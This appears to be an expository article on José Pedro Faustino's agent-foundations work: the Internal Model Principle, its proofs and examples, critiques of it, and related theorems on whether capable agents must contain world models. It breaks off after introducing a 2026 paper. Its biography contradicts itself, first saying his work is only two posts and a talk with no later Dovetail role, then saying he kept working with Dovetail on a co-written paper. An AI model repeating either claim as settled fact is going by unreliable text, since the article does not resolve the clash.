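# José Pedro Faustino's agent-foundations work: the Internal Model Principle, abstraction and natural latents

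## Faustino, the Dovetail fellowship and the question it asked

José Pedro Faustino is a Brazilian student of mathematics and computer science who has written on agent foundations, the mathematical and conceptual study of what agents are and what structure they must have. His signed work consists of two posts explaining the Internal Model Principle (IMP) and a talk about it. The IMP comes from control theory, the mathematics of keeping a system such as a heated building or an aircraft in a desired condition. According to the principle, a successful regulator contains, under stated conditions, a model of its environment. The principle interested researchers in agent foundations because they want to know whether anything that behaves like an agent must contain a model of the world. Faustino wrote the posts between late 2024 and 2025 as a fellow of Dovetail, a small research group.

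### The fellowship

Faustino came to the group as an undergraduate at the University of São Paulo. According to his profile in Dovetail's *Contributors*, he has done undergraduate research on partial differential equations, which relate a quantity's rates of change with respect to several variables. He first heard about AI safety at Condor Camp, which FGV, a Brazilian university, describes as an annual immersion for talented students in the world's most pressing problems. He studied Jacob Hilton's Deep Learning Curriculum on a grant, and he created and taught CondorXL, a deep learning programme for former participants of the camp. According to the profile, he is excited about "pretty much anything that involves math and proving theorems".

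Alex Altair, an independent researcher and former fellow of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, advertised the fellowship in *Work with me on agent foundations* in September 2024, offering $25 an hour for about 20 hours a week over three months, with a decent chance of an extension. A $60,000 grant from the Long-Term Future Fund paid for it. Altair's *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* (2025) lists 14 applications, 4 interviews and 3 acceptances. A fourth place went automatically to someone from a project he had led at AI Safety Camp, a programme for part-time research teams. This was evidently Alfred Harwood, the only one of the four fellows listed as a teammate in Altair's *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*. By mid-February 2025 the four had together earned about $24,000 for roughly 1,000 hours of work, and Altair extended the fellowship by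 four months.

Harwood had a physics doctorate from University College London on feedback loops in quantum mechanics. Dalcy Ku was an undergraduate at Harvard, and Daniel C was taking a master's degree in applied mathematics at Imperial College London. Altair later regretted that each fellow had a separate project, because it reduced collaboration and made the work harder for him to follow. The group met weekly, mostly for check-ins, and fellows also arranged to read papers and textbooks together, including John Wentworth's posts on natural latents.

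Faustino thanks Altair, Harwood and Dalcy for comments on his first post, *Distilling the Internal Model Principle*. Harwood also wrote an explainer, *The Internal Model Principle*, and thanks "Alex, Dalcy, and Jose" for reading the draft. Altair was interested in adapting the theorem before Faustino was. The 2024 advertisement proposed two projects on it: reworking the IMP for controllers that regulate the outside environment, and proving that approximate regulation requires an approximate model. Faustino's second post, *Distilling the Internal Model Principle part II*, ends with both proposals in nearly the same words. Altair also tried to hire contractors to write out the proof of the IMP in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, but concluded that the job would cost far more than it was worth.

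By Altair's count, the fellows produced four explainers, two posts with small original results and two opinion pieces in the first period. They produced no papers, "essentially because I don't think we got any results yet", he wrote in the retrospective. He explained that new people need about three months to learn the field, and that agent foundations lacks the kind of small experiment that can fill a paper in that time. He had also steered the fellows towards explainers, because he thought that most research is badly explained and that writing an explanation exposes the limits of one's own understanding. Faustino's two posts were part of this effort. The theorem in them is by the control theorist W. M. Wonham, in the version given in Kai Cai and Wonham's 2019 textbook. Faustino contributed the simplified version, the examples and the discussion of what the theorem might mean for agents.

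Both posts carry a note that he wrote them during the fellowship, so they date from between autumn 2024 and mid-2025. The talk was part of an online event for the whole cohort. The programme in *Dovetail's agent foundations fellowship talks & discussion* lists his talk, "Agent Structure Problem and Internal Model Principle", between Daniel C's on the building blocks of ontologies and Harwood's on whether agent-like behaviour generalises. Altair's 2025 accounts include $200 for running the talks and editing the videos, so the event had taken place by then.

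Dovetail continued, but Faustino has no documented role in its later work. Harwood became its co-leader, and a grant from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency paid for a new round of fellows, with applications open until 15 September 2025. Dovetail (2025) no longer included the IMP among the sample projects it offered them, although Dovetail (2026) still named world models as a recurring research theme. Faustino is not among the five speakers in *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks & discussion*, which covers January and February 2026. He had probably left by then, though the list ended with a note that more talks would follow.

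### Behaving like an agent and being built like one

The first half of Faustino's title refers to the problem that much of the group worked on. Dovetail's *Agent structure problem* presents it as a "pre-formal conjecture" that a system with agent-like behaviour probably has agent-like structure. Behaviour is what the system does to its surroundings, and structure is how it works inside. Researchers look for a world model, whose states represent the outside world and how it changes, and a search process that uses the model to choose actions. Scott Garrabrant wrote a short post about the idea in 2019, and Wentworth later made it better known and offered a bounty for progress.

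Wentworth's *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022) takes up a precise target that Thomas Kwa had proposed. The premise is that a system reliably brings distant parts of the world into a narrow range of their possible states. A construction firm does this when it builds a bridge, because very few of the possible arrangements of a region's steel and concrete form one. The desired conclusion is that the system very likely has an internal world model and a search process, with a probability that approaches 1 as the system's size or optimising power grows. Nobody had proved such a result when Wentworth wrote.

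A theorem of this shape is called a selection theorem. It starts from a criterion by which some process, such as evolution or the training of a neural network, keeps some systems and discards others, and it derives a property that the survivors must have. Altair framed the agent structure problem in the same terms, asking whether filtering a class of behaving things for agent-like behaviour leaves things with agent-like structure. Faustino's second post sets out Altair's loose formalism for this. A policy receives an observation, updates its internal state and acts; the environment then changes and returns a new observation. The formalism scores every policy on its performance across many environments, and it also needs a function that gives each policy a degree of agent structure between 0 and 1. The hoped-for theorem would guarantee that a policy's degree of structure is at least 1 − ε,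 where ε depends on such things as the policy's performance, its number of parameters and the length of its training. The guarantee is empty when ε = 1, so the task is to find an ε that shrinks to zero in some sensible limit.

Dovetail sees value in either answer. If the conjecture is mostly true, an observer could put a lower bound on how agentic an AI system is from its performance alone, which matters because the group considers agents more dangerous than other systems. If it is false, there can be systems that perform reliably across many environments without being agents, and society might prefer to build those.

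The obvious counterexample is a look-up table with one row for every situation a system could meet, each listing the best move. A machine that follows the table would do as well as any agent without predicting anything or searching through plans. Faustino expects such a table to have the least agent structure of all policies. Any theorem that infers agent structure from performance therefore has to restrict the class of policies to exclude it.

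Harwood worked out one such restriction, program length, in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*. Suppose a black box seems to compute some function. No finite set of tests can rule out a lookup table inside it, because a table can reproduce any finite set of answers. But a program that computes the function stays the same length however many inputs one tries, while a table must store every input tested and its output. A table that spelled out one hundred inputs and one hundred outputs of a billion bits each would take up at least 200 billion bits.

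Compression shortens the table but does not stop it growing. Suppose the table has N entries, counting both inputs and outputs, and the i-th distinct string occurs nᵢ times and has a code of lᵢ bits. The table then takes up Σ nᵢlᵢ bits. A program can only tell the entries apart if the code is uniquely decodable, and all such codes satisfy the Kraft–McMillan inequality, Σ 2^(−lᵢ) ≤ 1. Minimising the total under this constraint gives lᵢ = log₂(N/nᵢ), so the most common strings get the shortest codes. If all the strings differ, the smallest possible table takes up N log₂ N bits. By this formula, a box with a 10,000-bit program cannot be just a table once it has answered 502 inputs correctly, provided that all 1,004 strings are different. The true threshold is lower because the formula leaves out the code that searches the table and decodes its entries.

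Readers of the post objected that real programs mix calculation with look-up, and that the specific algorithm matters far more for predicting what a black box will do than whether it is a table. Harwood granted that mixed cases exist. To the second point, he replied that a finite table must fail somewhere if the possible inputs outnumber its rows, so knowing the structure helps to predict behaviour on untested inputs. That seems right, and it is the reason to care about structure. Still, the argument rules out only a look-up table. A box that passes the test might contain a world model or a short formula, and Harwood calls the result a "(very weak!)" selection theorem.

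### Readings, cells and kernels

Going from "this is not a table" to "this contains a model" requires a definition of a model. The IMP provides one using only sets and maps between them, and Faustino's first post defines the terms from scratch.

Let X be the set of states a system can be in, and let γ be a map that assigns to each state x a reading γ(x). Where γ sends many detailed states to one reading, it is a coarse-graining. Faustino borrows an example from Cai and Wonham: a voltmeter that is perfectly accurate but displays only two decimal places. The voltage can be any real number. A display of 1.23 V means that the voltage lies between 1.225 V and 1.235 V, and the meter gives no means of telling where. The readings thus cut the line of possible voltages into intervals 0.01 V long. (Strictly, each endpoint must go to one of its two neighbours, so that no voltage has two readings.)

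These intervals are the cells of the map, and the kernel is another description of the same division. The kernel of γ is the set of all pairs of states that γ cannot tell apart:

ker γ = {(x, y) : γ(x) = γ(y)}

The pair (1.226, 1.234) is in the voltmeter's kernel because both voltages give 1.23. The pair (1.234, 1.236) is not, even though its voltages are closer together, because 1.236 gives 1.24. A kernel is always an equivalence relation. Every state is paired with itself, order within a pair doesn't matter, and if x gives the same reading as y and y the same as z, then x gives the same reading as z. Any equivalence relation divides X into non-overlapping cells, and any such division defines an equivalence relation, so a kernel can be described either way.

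Kernels also let us compare how much information two readings give. Faustino writes E₁ ≤ E₂ when every pair in E₁ is also in E₂. The smaller relation relates fewer pairs of states, so it has finer cells and carries more information. Suppose someone copies the voltmeter's display into a notebook without the last digit, so that 1.23 becomes 1.2. Voltages with the same display still get the same entry, but so do many voltages with different displays. The display's kernel is therefore smaller than the notebook's. In general, anything worked out from a reading alone never separates two states that give the same reading.

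The finest relation on this scale, written ⊥ and pronounced "bottom", pairs each state only with itself, so every cell holds a single state. A map whose kernel is ⊥ is one-to-one, or injective. Different states always have different readings, so a reading identifies the state exactly. If every possible reading also comes from some state, the map is a bijection, and the readings are just new labels for the states. The voltmeter is far from injective, because each display corresponds to infinitely many voltages.

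Two coarse meters together can distinguish voltages that one cannot. If a second meter has cells that are also 0.01 V long but start 0.005 V lower, one of them runs from 1.220 V to 1.230 V. Two voltages are now indistinguishable only if neither meter can separate them, which means the pair is in both kernels. The combined cells are therefore 0.005 V long. A single instrument can also distinguish more states if the system changes between readings, because two states that give the same reading now may give different readings later.

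## The theorem Faustino explained, step by step

### From heaters to sets and functions

A heating system is the simplest case of the principle. Suppose a heater's output is proportional to the error, the gap between the desired temperature and the actual one. A room that steadily loses heat needs constant heating, but this heater would switch off at zero error, so the room settles slightly too cold. Engineers fix this with an integrator, a component that adds up the error over time and sets the heater's output according to the total. Once the error reaches zero, the total stops changing and the heater stays at its current level. The integrator then holds a constant value without any outside signal, just as the heat loss stays constant, and in that limited sense it is a model of the disturbance.

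The integrator is also the familiar example in Wonham's *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (2018). Error feedback alone can reduce the error, but only with a high gain, meaning a strong response to small errors. Adding an internal model of the signal to be tracked brings the final error to exactly zero, even if the system's parameters are somewhat off. The IMP is the converse claim, that a regulator which performs this well must contain such a model.

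*The internal model principle of control theory* (Wonham and Francis, 1976) treated linear systems. Wonham's *Towards an Abstract Internal Model Principle* (1976) extended the result to abstract automata, machines that step from state to state by a fixed rule. This version needs no differential equations or geometry. Faustino explains a later form of it, from section 1.5 of Wonham and Cai's textbook *Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems* (2018, copyright 2019).

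### A rule for the controller

Faustino's first post reduces the theorem to two sets and two maps. He asks the reader to imagine a friendly AI that oversees a much more capable one, and warns against taking the picture too seriously. The observed system has a set of states X and an update rule α, so that state x becomes α(x) one step later. The overseer, which he also calls the controller, receives the reading γ(x). The overseer's state is that reading, and XC is the set of all such readings.

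A controller that tracks the system by itself must be able to get from its present state to its next one without a fresh reading. This is possible only if the present reading settles the next reading. Faustino therefore imposes the feedback condition:

if γ(x) = γ(y), then γ(α(x)) = γ(α(y))

In terms of kernels, ker γ ≤ ker γ∘α, where γ∘α means "apply α, then take the reading".

The controller's rule αC now follows. Take any controller state c, pick a system state x with γ(x) = c, and let αC(c) be γ(α(x)). Several states x may give the reading c, but the choice makes no difference, because the feedback condition gives them all the same next reading. The rule satisfies

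αC∘γ = γ∘α

Under the equation, reading the system and then updating the controller gives the same result as updating the system and then reading it. αC is the only controller update rule that satisfies the equation, because its value at γ(x) must be γ(α(x)), and every controller state is the reading γ(x) of some x.

Conversely, if any rule satisfies the equation, two states with the same reading must have the same next reading. So at this stage the theorem adds little to its assumption, because a controller can run on its own exactly when such a rule exists.

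Faustino's first example shows how weak the result is. A robot walks along the integers, moving one unit right per step, so α(n) = n + 1. The controller registers only whether the robot's position is odd or even. Two positions with the same parity still have the same parity after a step, so the feedback condition holds, and αC alternates between "odd" and "even". The alternation is correct but leaves out nearly everything about the robot. The controller's states would be the same if the robot started at 1,007 instead of 7, walked left, or hopped back and forth between 0 and 1.

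### Telling states apart over time

The obvious remedy is to require a different reading for every state. Faustino asks for something that looks weaker, the observability condition: any two different states must give different readings at some step, now or later. Formally, the kernels of γ, γ∘α, γ∘α² and so on have only ⊥ in common, the relation that pairs each state with itself alone:

⋂ₙ ker(γ∘αⁿ) = ⊥

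The walking robot fails this condition. Positions 7 and 9 are both odd, and their parities agree at every later step.

An example that meets it is the map α(x) = 2x mod 1, which doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part. In binary, this shifts every digit one place to the left and removes the digit that crosses the point. Let γ read only the first digit after the point. The numbers 5/8 and 3/4 are 0.101 and 0.110 in binary, so both readings are 1. One step later the numbers are 1/4 and 1/2, or 0.010 and 0.100, and the readings are 0 and 1. Any two different numbers differ in some digit, and that digit eventually reaches the front, where γ reads it. (Some numbers, such as 1/2, have two binary expansions, 0.1000… and 0.0111…, and we use the first kind.) If its successive readings are recorded, γ therefore has what Faustino calls infinite precision, even though each reading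 is a single digit.

But this example fails the feedback condition. A reading of 1 is followed by 0 if the number is 5/8 and by 1 if it is 3/4, so the current digit does not determine the next one, and no rule αC exists. The readings are informative because each adds information that the previous one did not contain, and a controller that runs on its own receives no such information.

The proof uses this conflict between the two conditions. Suppose that both hold and that γ(x) = γ(y). By the feedback condition, α(x) and α(y) also have the same reading. Applying it again shows that α²(x) and α²(y) do too, and so on at every step. Since x and y never give different readings, they are the same state by observability, so γ is one-to-one. Faustino puts the argument in terms of kernels. The feedback condition produces a rising chain, ker γ ≤ ker γ∘α ≤ ker γ∘α² ≤ …, so the pairs common to all the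 kernels are the pairs in ker γ. By observability, the relation formed by these common pairs is ⊥, so ker γ = ⊥.

The controller is now an exact copy of the system under different labels, which makes it a faithful model. But Faustino acknowledges that the simplified theorem covers only controllers whose every reading already identifies the complete state of the system, because a one-to-one γ satisfies both conditions automatically. The friendly AI would need as many states as the more capable AI it oversees. He wrote the second post to avoid this requirement.

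### Placing the environment in the world

In the general version, X is the set of states of a whole world, including the controller and whatever it regulates. When the world is in state x, the controller's state is still γ(x). Faustino uses the textbook's example of a chemical plant that must stay at a constant temperature while the weather outside changes. A controller runs the plant's heaters and air conditioners. The environment has its own set of states XE and its own rule αE, and nothing in the plant affects it.

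A map i places the environment in the world. For each environment state e, i(e) is a complete state of the world that goes with it: the weather is e, and the heaters and the plant have settled accordingly. The map must be one-to-one, and it must respect time:

i(αE(e)) = α(i(e))

Letting the weather change and then looking up the corresponding world gives the same result as letting the whole world take a step. So a world that starts in one of the states i(e) stays within the set of those states, i(XE).

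The good states K are those in which regulation has succeeded, such as those where the plant is at the right temperature. The regulation condition is that i(XE) lies inside K. Wonham's 2018 note also requires that the world eventually reaches i(XE) from every starting point and stays there. Faustino leaves this out, and the three conclusions don't depend on it. But without it, the regulation condition can hold even if the world never reaches a good state from most starting points.

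The feedback condition now applies only to good states. If x and y are both in K and have the same reading, they also have the same reading one step later. Outside K, the controller may respond to anything. The name puzzled Harwood, because a controller that ignores its surroundings seems to be doing the opposite of feedback. Harwood's explainer traces the name to the standard diagram of a regulator, in which the difference between the output and the target drives the controller. In a good state that difference is zero, so no outside signal arrives and only the controller's own state determines what it does next. The integrator in the heating example behaves this way.

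Many good controllers do not meet the feedback condition. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) give the example of control with noise and a margin for error in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*. A thermostat keeping a draughty room between 19 °C and 21 °C has to respond to draughts while the temperature is still within that range. Its next state then depends on more than its present one, so it fails the feedback condition even if it works well.

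Wonham gives a partial answer, which Faustino's posts do not cover. Wonham derives the feedback condition from robustness, which requires regulation to stay perfect when the parameters of the environment, the plant and the controller change. If the controller's parameters are fixed and the others vary, Wonham's equations imply that the controller's present and next states stay the same while the states of the environment and the plant vary. If these variations reach every possible state of the environment and the plant, the controller's next state must depend on its present state alone. This replaces one strong assumption with another, since real disturbances rarely range so widely, but robustness is at least a property an engineer would want.

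Faustino's proof also assumes that every controller state occurs in some good state, that is, γ(K) = XC. The proof uses this to pick a good state for each controller state, but Faustino lists the condition only in a later summary. If a controller state occurred only in bad states, the feedback condition would not determine what follows it, and the controller's rule would not be unique. Harwood states the assumption explicitly and prefers to treat it as a definition of XC, ignoring controller states that never occur in K. This does not quite work for the whole of K, because a good state can be followed by a bad one whose controller state may be among those ignored. The problem does not arise within i(XE), because a world that starts there never leaves.

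### The three conclusions

The first conclusion is that exactly one controller rule αC satisfies αC(γ(x)) = γ(α(x)) for every good state x. The proof is the same as before, except that x now comes from K. Because γ(K) = XC, each controller state c has a good state x with γ(x) = c, and the proof defines αC(c) as γ(α(x)). The feedback condition on K ensures that every such x gives the same value.

The second is that the controller tracks the environment. Write m(e) for γ(i(e)), the controller state that goes with environment state e. By the regulation condition, i(e) is a good state, so the controller's rule applies to it:

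αC(m(e)) = γ(α(i(e))) = γ(i(αE(e))) = m(αE(e))

The middle step uses the requirement that i respect time. If the controller is in the state that matches today's weather and follows its own rule for one step, it reaches the state that matches tomorrow's. The "internal model" in Faustino's post is the set of all states m(e), together with the rule αC restricted to them.

Tracking alone still allows the odd-even controller, so the third conclusion, faithful tracking, also requires observability, this time only for states in i(XE). Suppose that x and y are in i(XE) and have the same reading. By regulation, both are good states, so the feedback condition gives them the same reading one step later. The next states, α(x) and α(y), are also in i(XE) and therefore good, so the same argument applies at every later step. Since the readings from x and y never differ, observability gives x = y. Hence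 γ is one-to-one on i(XE), and because i is also one-to-one, different environment states always go with different controller states.

Faustino's written proof of this last step contains a slip. He states observability for i(XE) but then uses it for K, and to connect the two he claims that each kernel on K is contained in the corresponding kernel on i(XE). The containment goes the other way, because i(XE) is a subset of K, so any two states in i(XE) that share a reading are also such a pair in K. The next line of his proof has the correct order, and the theorem holds. The simplest fix is to use observability on i(XE) throughout, as in his definition.

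Faithful tracking gives each environment state its own controller state, so the controller needs at least as many states as the environment. Suppose an engineer describes the surroundings of the chemical plant using ten possible temperatures and ten possible pressures. That makes 100 environment states, so a faithful controller needs at least 100 states. Adding three grades of water quality raises the minimum to 300. The controller only has to match the environment as the engineer has described it, whereas in the simplified theorem it has to match the whole world.

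That description is adjustable, and Harwood uses this to defend the observability condition. If two environment states never lead to different controller states, one can merge them into a single state. Wonham likewise notes that the condition becomes unnecessary if one replaces the environment with its "observable factor", which is what remains after such merging. The defence is reasonable, since nobody would expect a controller to model differences that never reach it, but it makes the conclusion much weaker. If one merges all the odd positions of the walking robot into one state and all the even positions into another, the two-state controller becomes a faithful model of a two-state robot. In Harwood's extreme case, the environment and the controller have one state each and match trivially.

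### A target on a ring

Faustino's worked example puts a target and an agent on a ring of N squares. With N = 5, the squares are numbered 0 to 4, and square 4 is next to square 0. A state of the world is a pair (i, j), where i is the target's square and j is the agent's. The target moves one square forward each step. The agent moves forward too if it is on the target's square, and otherwise stays put. The environment is the target's position, the good states are the five pairs with i = j, and the reading is the agent's position, γ(i, j) = j. Each target position e corresponds to the world state (e, e).

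From (3, 1), the world develops as follows:

(3, 1) → (4, 1) → (0, 1) → (1, 1) → (2, 2) → (3, 3) → …

The agent waits on square 1 for three steps until the target reaches it, and from then on the two move together. From any starting point, they are moving together within four steps, so this example also meets Wonham's stronger condition that the world always ends up in i(XE).

The five good states have five different readings, so γ is one-to-one on them, and feedback and observability both hold there. (Faustino derives observability here from feedback and regulation, but the odd-even robot shows that these do not imply it.) Outside K the feedback condition fails. The states (1, 1) and (3, 1) both have the reading 1, but their next readings are 2 and 1, because the agent moves in one case and waits in the other. This is why the general theorem imposes the condition only on good states.

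The controller's rule also needs a correction. Faustino writes that αC(j) is j + 1 if i = j and j if i ≠ j, but a rule for the controller alone cannot depend on i. The theorem derives αC only from the good states, where i always equals j, so αC(j) = j + 1, with 4 followed by 0. This is the target's own rule, as the theorem guarantees. It does not describe a waiting agent. In the state (3, 1), αC would send the agent to square 2, but the agent stays on square 1.

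Faustino explains the difference between tracking and following with the example of two dogs chasing a beetle. One dog keeps running to where the beetle is and always arrives a step late. The other understands how the beetle moves and runs to where it is going to be. In Faustino's reading, the theorem guarantees the second kind of pursuit. On the ring, this is true once the agent and the target have met. When the target then goes from 2 to 3, the agent does too, in the same step. The comparison slightly overstates the agent's ability, because the agent reaches the target by standing still, and the theorem does not explain how it came to have the right rule.

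The ring also shows that requiring a map i is a strong assumption. If the agent also has a lamp that it switches on or off at every step, the lamp is part of the agent's state. After five steps, the target is back where it started but the lamp is in the opposite state, so the world as a whole has not returned to its starting state. No map i can then respect time, and the theorem does not apply, even though the agent still tracks the target perfectly. Earlier versions of the theorem make a corresponding assumption, that each environment state eventually goes with exactly one state of the whole system. Baltieri and colleagues single out this assumption as strong and hard to motivate. They show that without it, the controller still has a model, but the model is of the whole system in its settled condition, including the controller itself.

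Faustino wrote that he found non-trivial examples very hard to construct, especially ones that satisfy both feedback and observability, and he asked readers to send him any they knew. They are hard to construct because, as his proof shows, the two conditions hold together within i(XE) exactly when γ is one-to-one, so anyone who builds an example must give every environment state its own controller state from the start.

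## Does the theorem say anything about agents?

In Faustino's view, little about agents follows from the theorem so far. In his second post, he treats the IMP as a candidate selection theorem that falls short because the controller is not properly an agent. The heaters in the chemical plant change the plant's temperature, but he counts the plant as part of the internal system, and nothing in it affects the weather. He compares the controller to a self-driving car whose surroundings are exactly the same wherever it is and whether or not it moves.

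He also objects that the theorem cannot describe a decision under uncertainty, because all its update rules are deterministic. He partly defends it on the grounds that it describes regulation after a system has settled, and he expects many settled systems to be nearly deterministic. This defence works better for a pair of synchronised clocks than for a thermostat in a draughty room, which is exposed to new disturbances however long it has been running. There are also so few non-trivial examples available that it is hard to tell which real systems the theorem covers.

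### What the theorem lacks

Faustino compares the theorem with Altair's loose formalism, where the guaranteed degree of agent structure, 1 − ε, depends on how well a policy performs across many environments. The IMP has no measure of performance for ε to depend on. A state of the world is either good or not, and the theorem does not apply if regulation fails for even one environment state. Its conditions also allow look-up tables. On the ring of five squares, the controller's rule could be a table with five rows (0 → 1, 1 → 2 and so on), and the controller would still have a faithful model.

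The theorem shows that the controller's rule is unique for a given world. Faustino also concludes that there is only one policy to consider, which is not quite right. The world's update rule α already includes the controller's behaviour, so a different controller makes a different world, and there are many possible policies. Suppose the agent on the ring runs two squares per step until it catches the target, instead of waiting for it. The world then goes from (3, 1) to (4, 3) to (0, 0), so the agent succeeds in two steps rather than three. The theorem applies to both agents but cannot rank their policies. It covers only the good states, where the agents behave alike, so it gives both the same rule, αC(j) = j + 1.

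The two extensions he proposes address these weaknesses. Altair's advertisement had already listed both. The first would show that approximate regulation implies an approximate model. Regulation would then come in degrees, which would provide a performance measure and a range of policies to compare, and the result would cover more real systems. The second would cover controllers that regulate the outside environment, which would make the controller more like an agent. Faustino thought the two together would give a selection theorem. Even so, that theorem would concern only the world model, and agent-like structure also includes a search process.

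### Clocks and a rock

Harwood, Altair and Faustino had wondered whether small changes could turn the IMP into a selection theorem. Harwood ended up listing seven improvements it would need. His requests for randomness and explicit actions match Faustino's criticisms. He also wants to relax the requirement that the controller run on its own in good states, which is close to Faustino's idea of approximate regulation. Tracking errors in real control systems usually become small without ever reaching zero, so the controller keeps receiving corrections. Harwood doubts that rounding small errors down to zero would solve this for chaotic systems. In the doubling map, for example, an error of 0.001 grows to 0.256 in eight steps.

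Harwood also asks for a notion of optimisation, with degrees of goodness, and for a model that extends beyond the good states in K. Faustino's criticisms hardly touch the states outside K. The theorem does not explain how a system gets into the good states, or what it does if something knocks it out of them. But an optimiser steers the world from bad states to good ones, and to do so it presumably needs a model of the bad ones too. Harwood's example is that a detailed model of utopia would help someone to live there, but not to get there from the present world.

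His last two requests, for a causal link and for conditions that are harder to satisfy, raise doubts about whether the IMP's "model" is a model at all. Suppose a clock in Brighton is the environment and a clock in Aberystwyth is the controller. Both show the right time, and a state is good if they agree. Each clock's current hour determines its next hour without any signal from the other, and different hours in Brighton go with different hours in Aberystwyth. The theorem's conditions hold, so the Aberystwyth clock faithfully models the Brighton one. But if someone turns the hands of the Brighton clock, nothing changes in Aberystwyth. Harwood expects an agent's world model to respond when the world changes, whereas the IMP requires only a correlation.

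Wonham's stronger condition requires the world to end up in the matched states from every starting point. This would exclude the clocks, because a Brighton clock that starts three hours fast stays three hours fast.

An example by Imran Thobani, which Harwood retells, is harder to dismiss. A radioactive rock lies by the sea. Its radioactivity falls predictably, so anyone who knows the initial level can work out how many hours have passed since the start of the day. Coarse-grain this to whether the number of hours is even or odd. One wave arrives every hour, and high waves alternate with low ones. If the wave at hour 0 is high, it flings the rock far up the beach. If it is low, it drags the rock down to the seabed. Later waves do not move the rock from either place. The state of the rock now gives the state of the sea:

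| Rock's place | Hours passed | Current wave |
|---|---|---|
| Beach | Even | High |
| Beach | Odd | Low |
| Seabed | Even | Low |
| Seabed | Odd | High |

The rock's place records what the first wave was, and its radioactivity records whether the waves have since alternated an even or an odd number of times. After hour 0 the rock changes without any input from the sea, so the feedback condition also holds. On any one day, the rock's even and odd states match the two kinds of wave one to one. Unlike the clocks, the rock ends up in a matching state whichever wave comes first. It therefore counts as a controller with a model of the waves, although it controls nothing. Thobani argues that such examples exist in almost any case where the controller contains a clock, because many regular environments match a suitably coarse measure of time.

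Irregular waves would break the match, since nothing after hour 0 affects the rock. This is why randomness matters so much to Harwood. A controller that runs on its own cannot keep track of a random environment, so one that succeeds there must be responding to it. Baltieri and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. They proved that whenever a controller has a model in the IMP's sense, one can also interpret it as a Bayesian filter, a system that holds beliefs about a hidden state and revises them as observations arrive. But the filter is degenerate, because its beliefs change over time without being affected by the observations.

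Harwood accepts the theorem's proof, and he thinks the older linear version does describe useful regulators. In one respect, he also prefers the IMP's idea of a model to that of the Good Regulator Theorem, a 1970 result from cybernetics. In the Good Regulator Theorem, the environment is a new random draw each time, and the controller's state must be a function of that draw. The IMP's controller also reproduces how the environment changes. Harwood would like to combine the two, so that a controller both responds to its environment and models its dynamics. He concludes that the IMP's current conditions are neither necessary nor sufficient for agent-like behaviour.

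### World models from performance

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, proves a theorem with both of the features Faustino wanted, since performance comes in degrees and the agent's actions change the world. The theorem starts from reinforcement learning rather than from the IMP. It assumes an environment with finitely many states, in which each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability and every state can be reached from every other. The agent sees the state exactly and chooses its actions without randomness. It is given goals with up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then another, and its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

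The proof extracts a model by offering the agent bets. Suppose that a robot can press a button which opens a door with probability 0.7. Its goal is to press the button ten times and either see it work at most k times or see it work more than k times, and its first action commits it to one of these alternatives. An ideal robot picks "more than k" for every k up to 6 and "at most k" from 7 onwards. An observer who knows only these choices can infer that the probability is close to 0.7. In general, the observer can estimate each transition probability P with an error of at most

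√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P = 0.5 and an agent achieves only half the best possible success rate, the error is at most 0.1 for n = 101 and 0.01 for n = 10,001. Even an unreliable agent therefore needs accurate knowledge if it can handle very long goals. However, Richens and colleagues proved that the behavior of an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes gives no useful bound on the probabilities, even if the agent is perfect.

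However, the theorem does not solve the agent-like structure problem. Its argument uses only the agent's choices, so it also applies to a look-up table that lists the right action for every goal and every history. Such a table contains a world model in the sense that someone could compute one from it. The theorem does not establish whether an agent consults a model or uses it to search through plans.

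Cifuentes, working at Dovetail, removed two of the assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extending the theorem to agents that choose at random and to agents that cannot see the state. Random choice makes the estimate less accurate and requires δ to be below 1/2, since an agent with δ = 1/2 could toss a coin between the two bets and reveal nothing. Cifuentes also showed that, for deterministic agents, goals with two alternatives are enough, such as "the first r tries all succeed" against "the first s tries all fail". The error then shrinks roughly as (log n)/n, faster than the original 1/√n.

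The extension to hidden states is less impressive than it sounds. It covers even a world in which every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that this is possible because the goals refer to the hidden states, so the agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. After its first action, moving at random until the required events have happened is as good as any other strategy, because there is no penalty for taking a long time. The agent only needs to know which bet is more likely to win. If the goals referred to observations instead, an agent in this world could be optimal without knowing any of the transition probabilities.

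These theorems also require the agent to do well on every goal in some class. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, asks only for low average regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best possible success rate, as a fraction of that rate. In the version with hidden states, a test prescribes a sequence of actions, and the agent bets on whether a certain kind of observation will follow. Let p be the probability that it will, and let m be the distance between p and 1/2. An agent that bets the wrong way with probability w then has a regret of

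w × 4m / (1 + 2m)

For p = 0.9 the regret is about 0.89w, so an agent with a regret of 0.05 on this test makes the wrong bet less than 6% of the time. When p is close to 1/2, wrong bets add almost no regret, so an agent can have low regret even if it often makes the wrong bet.

The same calculation shows that the agent needs a memory. Suppose two histories end in the same observation but call for opposite bets, both with high confidence. An agent whose memory is the same after both histories must bet the same way, so it will do badly after one of them. Low regret on such pairs therefore requires a memory that depends on what the agent has observed, which is the responsiveness that Harwood found missing in the clocks. Nayebi also shows that if two agents approach zero regret on the same tests, and neither memory keeps distinctions beyond those the tests reward, their memories match up to a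 relabelling.

How much this proves depends on the tests. Events with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9 call for the same bet, so even perfect betting does not show that the agent can tell them apart. Nayebi proves this limit and shows that recovering the probability takes repeated bets on the same event at different odds. The tests are also questions about the future in which the agent does not choose the actions, so it is not very surprising that an agent that answers them well must be able to predict. Nayebi replies that using a separate bet loses no generality, because any agent could commit internally to one of two plans before acting.

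### Faustino's own world-model theorem

Faustino kept working with Dovetail after the fellowship, and his signed work includes a research paper as well as the two posts and the talk. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) lists Harwood and Faustino as equal contributors. The three researchers take their setting from a paper by Richens and colleagues rather than from the IMP, but they find that paper's class of goals unnatural. Their own agent has to maximise only one reward, which can be any non-constant function of the state.

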